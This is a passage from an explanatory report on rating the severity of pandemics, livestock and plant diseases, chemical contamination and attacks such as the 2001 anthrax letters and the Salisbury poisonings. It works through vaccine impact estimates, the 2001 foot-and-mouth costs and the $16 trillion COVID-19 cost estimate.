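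Watson and colleagues modelled the epidemic separately in 185 countries and territories, leaving out China. They adjusted the level of transmission in each country until the model matched that country's death figures, then ran the model again without vaccines. The difference in deaths between the two runs was their estimate of how many deaths vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They estimated 14.4 million using reported COVID-19 deaths and 19.8 million using excess deaths, which they consider more complete.

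On the second estimate, vaccines cut the year's deaths from 31.4 million to 11.6 million, a factor of 0.37. Directly protecting the people vaccinated averted about 15.5 million deaths, while indirect effects such as reduced spread averted only about 4.3 million. In the city example, by contrast, stopping the spread saved nearly everyone. COVID-19 vaccines had less opportunity to stop the spread because they arrived a year into the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, and most countries gave the first doses to older people and health workers. The vaccines also blocked only some infections, and many governments relaxed restrictions as more people got vaccinated.

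In 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues published a much lower estimate of about 2.5 million deaths averted by vaccines (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) between the start of vaccination and October 2024 (HealthDay, 2025). That is about an eighth of Watson's higher figure, even though it covers nearly four years instead of one. They estimated that vaccines averted one death for every 5,400 doses, while Watson's estimate works out to one for every 280. Some difference per dose is expected because many later doses were boosters for people who already had some immunity.

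In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis attributes the earlier, higher estimates to overestimated effectiveness, too little allowance for fading protection and less credible fatality rates. The disagreement is easier to follow as a multiplication:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × chance they would otherwise have been infected × fatality rate × effectiveness

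If two teams differ by a factor of two on each of the last three terms, their answers differ by a factor of eight, which is about the size of the gap. Effectiveness alone can't explain a gap that large. The National Academy of Medicine's figures range from 86% down to 50%, a factor of 1.7, though they cover hospital admissions and only two of the vaccines. Indirect protection doesn't explain it either, because Watson's estimate for direct protection alone is six times Ioannidis's total. Most of the gap probably comes from the fatality rate and from how many people would have caught the virus without a vaccine.

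The higher estimate is weak in one respect, because Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, and frightened people would have stayed at home, so fewer than 31.4 million would have died. The researchers say that their result depends heavily on this assumption. But longer restrictions would also have done harm that a count of deaths would not include.

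A third estimate suggests that 2.5 million is too low. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Brown University used all-cause death rates in 141 countries to estimate that vaccines had averted 2.4 million deaths by August 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. If both figures were right, vaccines would have saved only about 100,000 more lives over the following three years. The study was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, so it isn't conclusive, but the true figure probably lies between Ioannidis's estimate and Watson's.

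Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the benefit at 14.8 million life-years, or only about six years for each death averted, because 90% of the people saved were over 60.

### A vaccine within 100 days

In 2021, CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took about three times as long. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated what difference the faster schedule would have made. Their main scenario started vaccination on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome became public and 232 days before vaccination really began. It assumed that each country then gave out doses at the pace it actually managed.

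| Scenario | Further deaths averted by the end of 2021 | Days of restrictions avoided per country |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier start, same restrictions | 8.33 million | None |
| Earlier start, restrictions lifted sooner | 5.76 million | 70 |
| Earlier start with better supply and delivery, same restrictions | 11.01 million | None |
| Earlier start with better supply and delivery, restrictions lifted sooner | 9.20 million | 133 |

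The first row averages about 36,000 deaths for each day of delay, although the number for a particular day depends on whether a large wave is coming. Lower-middle-income countries would have gained the most, with 4.80 million deaths averted, compared with 1.33 million in high-income countries. Most poorer countries, unlike rich ones, had not vaccinated many people before the Delta variant arrived. The table also shows that a country can use an earlier vaccine partly to save lives and partly to reopen schools and businesses.

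These numbers are more useful for comparing scenarios than for forecasting. The model extends the one Watson and colleagues used, so it probably overstates the benefit of vaccines for the same reasons. Barnsley and colleagues consider the 11.01 million scenario unlikely, since countries with that many vaccines would have lifted restrictions earlier. CEPI funded the work, which evaluated CEPI's own goal, though the researchers say they designed it freely. The study also concerns a virus for which several vaccines worked well, while scientists have tried for decades to produce a good vaccine for some other diseases without success.

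The world can't yet meet the target for most threats. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes it as "not yet achievable in many areas". The secretariat, a temporary body that tracks progress, found the biggest decline in treatments, where several programmes had paused or closed. Its *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) adds that most products in development have stalled at the first phase of human trials. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and it has not yet settled who will track progress after that.

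Lack of funding is a large part of the problem. Research funding for vaccines, treatments and tests was already falling in 2024 and fell further with the cuts of 2025. The secretariat reports that the United States closed Project NextGen, a federal programme for pandemic countermeasures, and a network of antiviral drug research centres. The US government also cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to TimesLIVE's *Vaccines are a national security issue, says global health official* (2026). CEPI replaced less than a twelfth of that amount, providing $54.3 million for late-stage development.

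CEPI wants to spend $3.6 billion between 2027 and 2031 and needs to raise $2.5 billion of it. In September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom, just under a tenth of what it needs to raise. WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026) reports that the Commission promised up to €73.7 million in May, but for 2026 and 2027, so much of that money comes before the new plan.

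CEPI's plan includes securing regional factory capacity for 1 to 2 billion doses, according to its launch announcement, which allAfrica republished as *Nigeria*. That would cover one dose each for an eighth to a quarter of the world's population. Other factories would add to this, but the figure shows why inventing a vaccine in 100 days is different from protecting people in that time.

There has been progress too. WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and African countries have expanded their vaccine manufacturing. The secretariat also expects AI to speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but warns that similar tools could make new biological threats easier to create. In June 2026, after a meeting on that subject, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former US policymakers, called for investment in AI-assisted countermeasures and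 disease surveillance in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. Even so, an assessor rating severity in 2026 should assume that a vaccine for an unfamiliar agent would take considerably longer than 100 days.

### When immunity fades or never existed

A population can become more vulnerable to a microbe even if the microbe doesn't change. Individual immunity often weakens over the years, and people born after a disease stops circulating never acquire immunity unless they are vaccinated.

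Suppose a disease has an R of 3 when everybody is susceptible, and 70% of people are immune. R is then 0.9, and outbreaks die out. Now suppose the disease disappears, vaccination stops, and births and deaths replace 1.5% of the population each year. After about three years, R would be above 1 if the disease returned. After 30 years, only about 44% of people would still be immune and R would be about 1.7, high enough for a large epidemic. A severity rating made in the first year would by then be much too low.

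The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to mention extinct pathogens in its threat scenarios and warned about the lack of immunity and countermeasures against them. But some eradicated diseases still have countermeasures. Health workers eradicated smallpox with a vaccine, and some governments still hold stocks of it. In such a case, it helps an assessor to know how many doses remain, whether they still work and how fast people could get them.

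Mirror organisms are a proposed extreme case, in which hardly anyone would have useful immunity. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human immune systems might largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, and recommended that nobody create one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

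Other scientists think the warning overstates the danger. Some doubt that a mirror bacterium could grow well outside a laboratory, because much of the food there would have the wrong handedness. Others point out that making one is still a long way off, and worry that strict rules would hold back useful research on mirror molecules. Only the doubt about growth is relevant to severity, since the difficulty of making the bacterium affects only how likely the scenario is.

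The scenario belongs at the top of any severity scale if the warning is right, but it may do very little harm if the critics are right about growth. An assessor should report both estimates and the assumption that separates them, rather than an average that neither side believes.

### Defences that need no drug or vaccine

Health workers contained SARS in 2003 without a vaccine, so an agent can do limited harm even if it meets none of the four conditions for a reliable countermeasure.

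Masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation all lower R. Suppose masks and better ventilation cut transmission by 20%, and isolating sick people cuts what remains by 25%. R then falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.9, the same as with the vaccine in the earlier example. These percentages are invented, and the real ones depend on the disease and on how many people cooperate. Good masks and air filters can work against many airborne microbes, so people can have them ready before anyone has identified a new microbe. Surveillance lets the response start sooner, which in the city example could mean acting when 1% of people have been infected instead of 10%.

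The COVID-19 models support this point indirectly. Watson and colleagues found that vaccines averted fewer deaths in countries such as New Zealand. These countries had kept infections very low by other means, so the model predicted smaller epidemics there even without vaccines. Similarly, evacuation, washing off a chemical and ordinary hospital care such as oxygen can save people from a poison that has no antidote.

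People have to keep up most of these defences for as long as the threat lasts, since the defences leave nearly everyone susceptible. Filtered air is an exception, because it costs money to install but takes little effort afterwards. Long restrictions also do harm, especially to children who miss school. A vaccine that gives lasting protection lets people return to normal, which is a large part of its value.

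When no countermeasure works, an assessor should estimate severity with the other defences people would realistically use, and state how long people would have to maintain them. Assuming no response would exaggerate the toll of a slow-spreading disease, while assuming perfect cooperation for two years would greatly understate the toll of a fast-spreading one.

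## Harm to animals, plants and the environment

Foot-and-mouth disease gets the lowest possible score on a scale based on human deaths. The virus infects cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals but poses no risk to people, according to *Foot and Mouth disease detected in Cyprus* (2026), a notice from Defra, the UK's farming and environment department. Yet the 2001 epidemic cost Britain more than £8 billion, and officials killed over six million animals to control it.

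Counting animal deaths as well as human deaths would only partly correct the score. Most adult animals recover from foot-and-mouth disease, and *Epidemiology and economics of foot-and-mouth disease* notes that in poorer countries this low mortality can lead people to overlook the economic harm. Frequent outbreaks there reduce what animals produce for a long time, and the losses fall on people with few savings. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* reports that more than 1.3 billion people worldwide depend on livestock for their living.

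### From one infected farm to lost exports

When vets confirm a disease like this in a country that was free of it, they usually kill the infected herd and often animals on neighbouring farms. The government then bans the movement of livestock, so farmers with healthy animals can't take them to market or to fresh grazing, and they have to keep feeding animals they had planned to sell. Other countries also stop buying livestock from the affected country.

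The size of the cull depends on how far the disease has spread, but a single case can close an export market. On 1 April 2026, laboratory tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease at one site in Botswana. The World Organisation for Animal Health suspended the disease-free status of ten of the country's veterinary zones, according to The Gazette's *EU Flags FMD Failure* (2026). The European Union then stopped accepting fresh meat from Botswana's export zones.

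A cull reduces supply, so food prices rise. After US farms lost tens of millions of hens to bird flu, the average price of a dozen eggs passed $6 in March 2025. Losing an export market lowers domestic prices, because farmers have to sell at home what they meant to sell abroad.

Total farm income can be a misleading measure of harm. If supply falls by 10% and the price rises by 40%, farmers as a group earn 26% more, even though those who lost their herds have nothing to sell.

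Trade rules can also keep farmers from using a vaccine that works. Countries that are free of foot-and-mouth disease without vaccinating have a separate trade status, so vaccination can delay the return of exports. In spring 2001 the British government drew up plans to vaccinate cattle in the worst-hit areas. It dropped the plans because farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers would not support them, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The Netherlands vaccinated that year but later slaughtered the vaccinated animals. It killed about 10,000 animals for each infected farm, compared with 2,000 in Britain. An assessor should therefore give a livestock vaccine full credit only if the country is willing to use it.

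### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, 2001

Vets confirmed the first case of the UK's 2001 foot and mouth outbreak on 20 February, when at least 57 farms already had the virus. The last of 2,030 cases came on 30 September. Officials killed 4,196,580 animals to control the disease, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis*. They killed another 2,048,769 for welfare reasons, because a ban on moving animals had stranded them. *The economic impacts of foot and mouth disease* reports that the cull took about 7% of UK cattle and 15% of sheep.

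The government banned livestock movements nationwide on 23 February. Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Parallels, differences and lessons*, cite an estimate that a ban three days earlier would have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller.

The table gives the National Audit Office's figures for the cost.

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Government payments to farmers for slaughtered animals | £1.4 billion |
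| Other direct costs to the public sector | £1.6 billion |
| Farming and the food chain, after compensation | £0.6 billion |
| Tourism and the businesses that supply it | £4.5–5.4 billion |
| Total | £8.1–9.0 billion |

Tourism bore 55% to 60% of the total and lost at least seven times as much as farming and the food chain. Local authorities had closed footpaths even in areas with no infection, and pictures of burning carcasses put visitors off. Some other accounts put tourism's loss at about £3 billion, probably because they count hotels and attractions but not their suppliers. By either estimate, an assessor who counted only the losses on farms would have missed the largest part of the harm.

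The cost to the whole economy was smaller, because many people who cancelled a trip to the countryside spent the money elsewhere. The Treasury put the net effect at less than 0.2% of gross domestic product, or under £2 billion. But farmers lost about a fifth of a year's income even after compensation, and the National Farmers' Union thought their uncompensated losses were more than twice the official figure. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* also lists serious mental health problems among farmers and vets as an effect of such outbreaks.

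Exports took almost a year to recover. Britain regained its disease-free status in January 2002, and the European Commission lifted the last restrictions on 5 February, four months after the final case.

Sumption and colleagues mention an argument that the control measures did far more harm than the disease would have done. The measures included a cull that killed many healthy animals and the closure of footpaths. But the fair comparison is with a Britain where the disease had become permanent, with lower production and restricted exports year after year, and nobody observed that. A severity rating only needs to assume the response a government would really make and count the harm from that response too.

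### Livestock outbreaks in 2025 and 2026

H5N1, a bird flu virus, has spread in US dairy cattle since March 2024. The outbreak seemed to be fading in spring 2026. Hogvet51 wrote in *OK People Move Along Nothing to See Here*, a post on a livestock disease blog, that *Science* magazine had reported at the time that 16 of 19 affected states appeared to be free of the virus.

That hope was premature. By July, Idaho had found the virus in 172 of its roughly 500 dairy herds, according to Hogvet51's *Bovine H5N1 Rebounding in Endemic Form* (2026). In Utah, the virus affected 1.2 million hens, and 22 dairies were under quarantine. The state opened an emergency loan programme because some farms had used up the aid available for lost milk and treatment. In October, Washington became the 20th state with infected cattle, according to Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026). By 20 November, ten states had "affected"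 status in the national milk-testing programme, according to Hogvet51's *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review* (2026).

The first US human H5N1 infection of 2026, in Washington that October, was reportedly mild. According to Avian Flu Diary's *Texas & Washington Report More H5N1 in Dairy Cows* (2026), the CDC had found no spread between people. The 2026 cattle outbreak would therefore score zero on human deaths so far. The virus might one day adapt to people, but that would be a pandemic scenario with its own rating. That possibility should not raise the cattle outbreak's rating, which should still reflect the dairies' losses despite the lack of human deaths.

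Hungary and Slovakia had foot-and-mouth outbreaks in spring 2025, and Cyprus had one in February 2026. Cyprus planned to cull at least 13,000 animals from 11 farms and vaccinate thousands more, according to AP's *Cyprus plans mass livestock vaccination to halt spread of foot-and-mouth disease* (2026). The island had exported just over €200 million of halloumi cheese in the first half of 2025, or about €15,000 for each animal in the cull. Most of that trade could continue because Britain, for example, still accepted heat-treated cheese. The value of exports at risk is therefore an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss is often much smaller.

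Outbreaks of African swine fever, a pig disease that doesn't infect people, surged in the European Union in 2025 and reached Spain for the first time in 31 years, according to The Pig Site's *African swine fever outbreaks surge across EU in 2025* (2026).

### The olive trees of Apulia

In 2013, Italian scientists identified the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* in dying olive trees in Apulia, the heel of Italy. The infection stops water moving through the tree, and no treatment cures it. It has since killed or badly damaged millions of olive trees.

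An infected tree can look healthy for a year or more, and its first scorched leaves look like drought damage. Growers had seen trees drying out for some time before anyone identified the cause, and by then the disease had spread across thousands of hectares. Many owners also resisted felling trees that their families had tended for generations. Protests and a criminal investigation halted the felling programme at the end of 2015.

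Late detection does more damage to trees than to crops that farmers sow every year. A farmer who loses a field of wheat can often sow again the next season, so the loss is one harvest. Suppose a replanted olive grove produces nothing for four years, then 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a normal crop, and a full crop from the ninth year. The grower loses the equivalent of six harvests. If the diseased area doubles every year and inspectors find the disease three years late, the area is eight times larger. The loss is then 48 times that of a wheat disease found promptly on the original area.

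Replanting cannot replace a 500-year-old tree within anyone's lifetime. In Apulia, it also depended on finding olive varieties that tolerate the infection. An assessor should therefore estimate losses from a tree disease over decades, whereas one or two seasons may be enough for a cereal.

### Contaminated land and lost species

Chemicals can remain in soil and water long after the people they harmed have recovered. In 1976, an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a very persistent poison. Nobody died at the time, but the authorities moved more than 700 people out of the worst-hit area and slaughtered over 75,000 animals to keep dioxin out of food. They divided the land into zones by the amount of dioxin in the soil, and workers later removed the topsoil from the most contaminated zone.

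How long such land stays closed depends partly on the clean-up standard, the level of contamination that a government accepts as safe. Suppose soil contains 16 times the permitted amount of a chemical, and half of what remains breaks down every five years. The land is usable again after 20 years. If the standard were four times stricter, the wait would be 30 years, and if it were four times looser, it would be 10. Two careful assessors could give the same spill different ratings because their countries have different standards. Digging out the soil shortens the wait but costs money, and the contaminated soil must then be disposed of.

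The response to a disease can also pollute land. In 2001, British officials disposed of about 600,000 tons of carcasses. They buried carcasses on more than 900 farms and burned them on more than 950. The National Audit Office counted over 200 water pollution incidents in England and Wales, only four of them major, and expected no lasting damage from any.

H5N1 killed more than 17,000 elephant seal pups in Argentina in 2023. Nobody restocks wild animals, so their populations have to recover by breeding. A population that grows by 5% a year needs about 14 years to recover from losing half its members, 61 years from losing 95%, and 94 years from losing 99%. A scale based on the percentage killed would treat losses of 99% and 100% as almost the same, although only the 100% loss is permanent.

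Disease can wipe out a species even when no one spreads it deliberately. A fungus that infects amphibian skin has spread around the world, partly through trade in live animals, and biologists blame it for the decline of hundreds of species and the extinction of dozens. They disagree about the exact number because some of the species vanished before anyone looked for the fungus. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* warns that losing a species also harms the animals and plants that depend on it.

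### What official schemes count

The UK's National Risk Register has separate scenarios for animal and plant disease. The Cabinet Office's *Human, animal and plant health* (2023) lists six in the 2023 edition: foot-and-mouth, avian influenza, African swine fever, African horse sickness and two plant pests, one of them *Xylella*. Environmental damage is one of the register's seven impact dimensions, so a scenario with no human deaths can still score highly.

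A livestock disease's rating is likely to depend largely on its cost. The register estimates that a major outbreak would cost hundreds of millions to billions of pounds, which is a 3 or a 4 on its cost bands. The National Audit Office's *Resilience to animal diseases* (2025) puts the cost of the 2001 epidemic at £13.8 billion in 2023–24 prices, which would be a 5, although it would have been a 4 in 2001 prices. If the bands stay the same while prices rise, the same disaster will gradually get a higher rating.

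Other schemes give less room to these harms. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* scores effects on health, healthcare, the economy and wider society, so the loss of a forest counts only if it affects one of those. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biodiversity loss and pollution but describes them in words, because the government considers traditional impact scoring less suitable for lasting, interconnected problems. The slowest ecological harms therefore have no score that can be compared with that of a flood or an epidemic.

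### Whether animals and ecosystems count in themselves

Some people think that harm to animals matters only when it harms people. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant held that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another. An official might defend a similar rule on the practical grounds that governments answer to citizens and that a farmer's financial loss already includes the value of the livestock.

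Jeremy Bentham argued that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer. If pain is bad when a person feels it, it is hard to explain why it would not be bad when a pig does. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 moved UK law some way towards this view by setting up a committee to examine how government policies affect animals as sentient beings.

The weight given to animals' lives can decide a rating. Most of the 6.2 million animals killed in 2001 were bound for slaughter anyway. If each lost six months of life, the total loss was 3.1 million animal-years. If one animal-year counts for a hundredth of a human year, that equals about 775 people each losing 40 years, which would score 4 on the register's scale for deaths. At a ten-thousandth, it equals about eight people and would score 1. On Kant's view, it would score nothing. No measurement can settle which weight is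 right, and the calculation leaves out fear and pain, which some people would count more heavily than lost time.

Ecosystems raise a different problem because a forest cannot feel anything. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth destroying every living thing just before dying. Most people think this would be wrong even though it would harm no human, which suggests that they value nature for its own sake. But they may be judging the destroyer's character rather than the loss.

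People who value species may support killing 10,000 infected wild animals to save a rare species, while people who value individual animals may object. A single score for "environmental harm" would hide that disagreement, so assessors should separately record the number of animals killed, the signs of suffering and the risk of extinction.

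## Economic loss, disrupted services and damage to security and trust

In 2001, foot-and-mouth disease cost British tourism far more than it cost farms, although tourists were not at risk of catching it. Agents that harm people cause similar indirect losses, as well as deaths and injuries. These losses are hard to estimate because they depend on how millions of uninjured people react.

### How a cascade develops

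A cascade can start with illness or with fear. Sick people miss work, and healthy people who fear falling ill avoid shops, buses and offices. Both groups may go to hospital. After the Tokyo sarin attack, more than 5,000 people sought care, nearly a hundred times the number with severe injuries.

If a hospital gets 20% more patients than usual while 10% of its staff are off sick, each remaining worker has a third more patients than usual (1.2 ÷ 0.9). If schools close and another 10% of the staff stay at home with their children, each worker has 50% more (1.2 ÷ 0.8). The school closures make care worse even though nobody else has caught the disease.

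Other services fail suddenly. A control room that needs eight of its ten operators can keep running with two absent but shuts down with three, disrupting everyone who relies on it. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government describes a "domino effect" in which a national power cut quickly disrupts water, communications and transport. For a pandemic, it tells businesses to plan for long staff absences and disrupted supplies from abroad. It also expects health and social care to face much higher demand for several years.

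Businesses lose output when their workers, parts or customers don't arrive. People who lose their jobs then spend less, which reduces sales at other businesses. Police and soldiers also fall ill, often while governments are giving them extra work, such as guarding sites or delivering supplies. Researchers who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare, so slow police responses and empty shelves are more realistic assumptions than riots.

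Some of these losses grow with the number of casualties and others hardly do. Hospital bills and sick leave depend on how many people fall ill. Testing, building closures and new security checks depend more on how many places might be unsafe and how frightened people are. A crude model is:

total loss = F + c × N

The cost of an event can be written as F + cN, where F is the cost of the alarm, c is the cost of each casualty, and N is the number of casualties. If F is $500 million and c is $10 million, an event with 5 casualties costs $550 million, and F makes up 91% of that. An event with 500 casualties costs $5.5 billion, and F makes up only 9%. Counting casualties is therefore a poor way to estimate the cost of a small event but a fairly good way to estimate the cost of a large one, provided that c includes the wider disruption.

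### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two US senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that does not spread from person to person. According to *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 22 people fell ill and five died. Nine of the 22 were postal workers, two of whom died.

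The response involved far more people than the disease did. The antibiotic figures in the table come from *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, and the number of samples from Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011).

| | Number | For each case of anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| People who fell ill | 22 | 1 |
| People advised to take antibiotics for 60 days | 10,300 | 470 |
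| People who started antibiotics | 32,000 | 1,450 |
| Samples that laboratories tested | 125,000 | 5,700 |

Officials advised only about a third of the people who started antibiotics to complete the course. Many of the others were probably taking a sensible precaution until officials knew more about who was at risk. Alarm also spread to places that no contaminated letter had passed through. Mail rooms closed around the country, and GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003) describes people far from the affected areas bringing suspicious powders to officials for testing.

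State and local officials told GAO that the work strained their laboratories and staff, and that they would have struggled to keep it up if the attack had been larger. So F in the formula uses up capacity as well as money, because a laboratory testing harmless powder has less time for real cases.

Zacchia and Schmitt (2018), in *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks*, estimated that medical care cost about $177 million. The largest share went to preventive treatment for people who had no indication that they had been near a contaminated letter. An earlier analysis from Concordia University in Montreal put the cost of testing 26 buildings and decontaminating seven at $320 million, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012).

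These costs total about $500 million, or $23 million for each person who fell ill. The total excludes delayed mail and lost business. The attack would score 1 for deaths and 3 for cost on the UK register's bands.

Contaminated buildings stayed closed after the outbreak ended. The Postal Service shut its two most heavily contaminated sorting centres, Brentwood in Washington and Trenton in New Jersey, and found contamination at 21 other postal sites. Brentwood did not resume full operation until December 2003. Trenton was still closed when GAO reported in September 2004, and managers hoped to reopen it in February 2005. The Hart Senate Office Building, where half of the senators had offices, was closed for about three months.

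Fear of another attack also caused disruption. In November 2003, a preliminary air test at a US Navy mail facility suggested anthrax, and the Postal Service closed 11 sites without waiting for confirmation. In the formula, this event has an N of zero but a nonzero F.

### Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018, officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, tried to kill Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former GRU officer whom a Russian court had convicted of treason. The attack left him, his daughter Yulia and the police officer Nick Bailey seriously ill, according to Coast FM's *Salisbury novichok poisonings Putin morally responsible*. All three survived.

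Nearly four months later, nerve agent that the attackers had abandoned poisoned two people in Amesbury, about seven miles away. Neither had any connection to the Skripals. Dawn Sturgess, 44, died on 8 July. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, survived with lasting ill effects. The two incidents caused one death and four serious illnesses.

The consequences for everyone else were much larger. Cleaning the affected sites took almost a year. Twenty-eight countries expelled a total of 153 Russian diplomats, according to *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (Temple Garden Chambers, 2025), a summary by barristers who worked on the inquiry. British prosecutors charged three men, but Russia refuses to extradite them.

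The public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, held everyone involved morally responsible for Sturgess's death. He found that her medical care was appropriate and that nobody could have saved her by the time an ambulance arrived. Russia denies any involvement.

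The inquiry also found failings in how British officials had managed the risk to Skripal, including too few regular written assessments. Hughes still thought it was reasonable for them to have judged that Skripal was not at significant risk of assassination. The Sturgess family disagreed and told reporters it was a "serious concern" that officials had not done an adequate risk assessment, according to RTÉ.

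The attack was still having political effects more than seven years later. When the report came out in December 2025, Britain sanctioned the whole of the GRU and summoned the Russian ambassador. Most of the harm falls under security and international order, two of the register's seven dimensions, so a score based only on deaths would rate the poisonings the same as a fatal car crash.

### Putting a price on harm

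Economists value this kind of damage using several methods, which cover different things. Direct costs are what people spend because of the event, such as hospital bills, laboratory tests and cleaning. Output loss is the value of the goods and services that the event kept people from producing. Economists usually estimate it by comparing the economy's actual or expected path with a forecast made before the event.

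Neither method includes the value of being alive. If a retired woman dies, output may not fall at all, although she and her family have lost a great deal. Economists account for this loss with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This figure applies to small risks across many people and is not the price of any particular person's life.

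Valued at $7 million each, the five anthrax deaths amount to $35 million, about one-fourteenth of the medical and clean-up costs. This ratio can be very different in a pandemic.

Adding these measures together can count the same loss twice. Suppose a café closes and loses £10,000 of sales, from which the owner would have paid £4,000 in wages, £3,000 to suppliers and £1,000 in tax. Adding all four figures gives £18,000, but the loss is £10,000.

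It is easy to make the same mistake with a death. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and dies 20 years before retirement would have earned another $1.2 million. The $7 million already includes most of that, because people value their lives partly for what they can earn and spend. Only the part that would have gone to others, such as taxes, is a separate loss. Similarly, if a severity rating scores deaths separately from economic loss, the economic score should leave out the value of a statistical life, or each death will raise the rating twice.

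### The $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19

Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, made the best-known estimate of what COVID-19 would cost the United States. In October 2020, they put the total at $16 trillion, which was about 90% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), or nearly $200,000 for a family of four. They assumed that the country would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021.

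| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Gap between forecasts made before and after the pandemic began, 2020–2030 | $7.59 trillion |
| Premature deaths | 625,000 deaths × $7 million | $4.38 trillion |
| Lasting illness | 3.15 million survivors of severe disease × 1/3 × 35% × $7 million | $2.57 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults × $20,000 | $1.58 trillion |
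| Total | | $16.12 trillion |

A little over half of the $16 trillion total is the value placed on lives and health, not money that anyone lost, so comparing the total directly with GDP or the national debt can mislead.

The output figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which forecasts the economy for Congress. Annual figures in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* show that the gap was $1.5 trillion in 2020 and about half of the total gap fell after 2022. The estimate therefore depended heavily on a slow recovery. The CBO figures are in 2012 prices, so converting them to 2020 prices would raise the output figure by more than a tenth.

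Cutler and Summers started with the roughly 190,000 deaths recorded by late September 2020 and assumed another 5,000 a week for a year, which gives about 450,000. They then added 40% for deaths from other causes. They valued each life at $7 million, which was deliberately cautious, since US regulators often use about $10 million. The higher figure would raise the combined cost of deaths and lasting illness by about $3 trillion, for a total of about $19 trillion.

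The health parts of the estimate do not value a year of healthy life consistently. Cutler and Summers priced a year of good health at $100,000 when they calculated the cost of anxiety and depression. At that rate, the $7 million they assigned to each death equals 70 years of good health, but in the age table they used, nearly four-fifths of the people who had died were 65 or older. If each death were counted as ten lost years of healthy life at $100,000 each, the 625,000 deaths would come to about $0.6 trillion instead of $4.4 trillion. Counting years of life, as DALYs do, instead of deaths would therefore lower the total estimate by nearly a quarter.

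Mental health is probably the weakest part of the estimate. The share of adults reporting symptoms of anxiety or depression rose from 11% in 2019 to 41% in July 2020, but the two figures come from different surveys. If half of the increase reflected differences between the surveys, the estimated mental health loss would fall to about $0.8 trillion. On the other hand, Cutler and Summers assumed that symptoms would last only a year and gave them a lower weight than many studies do.

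There seems to be little double counting of deaths. About 130,000 of the 625,000 people would have been under 65. If each had produced $100,000 a year until 2030, the overlap with lost output would be about $0.13 trillion, less than 2% of the lost output. The overlap between lost output and mental distress is harder to judge, because some people were anxious about income that the first row already counts as lost.

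The two largest parts of the estimate were soon out of date. The economy recovered faster than the CBO expected and regained its pre-pandemic size in the first half of 2021. If the gap had closed after 2022, lost output would be $3.7 trillion even using the CBO's figures for the first three years. The country eventually reported more than 1.1 million COVID-19 deaths, which come to $7.7 trillion at $7 million each.

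With those two changes, the total is about $15.6 trillion, and lost output makes up a quarter of it instead of nearly half. The total is almost the same as before mainly because two large errors in the original largely offset each other. If lasting illness rose in proportion to deaths, the total would be about $19 trillion.

In 2023, Jakub Hlávka and Adam Rose of the University of Southern California put the loss of output alone at about $14 trillion by the end of that year, much more than the earlier estimate of lost output. Spread over four years, that would mean the economy was on average about a seventh smaller than it would have been without the pandemic. The CBO had projected a shortfall of about 8% for 2020, the worst year, so the $14 trillion figure looks too high. The two estimates differ partly in what they assume would have happened without the pandemic, and a severity rating that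 cites either figure should state that assumption next to it.

### Readiness, attribution and escalation

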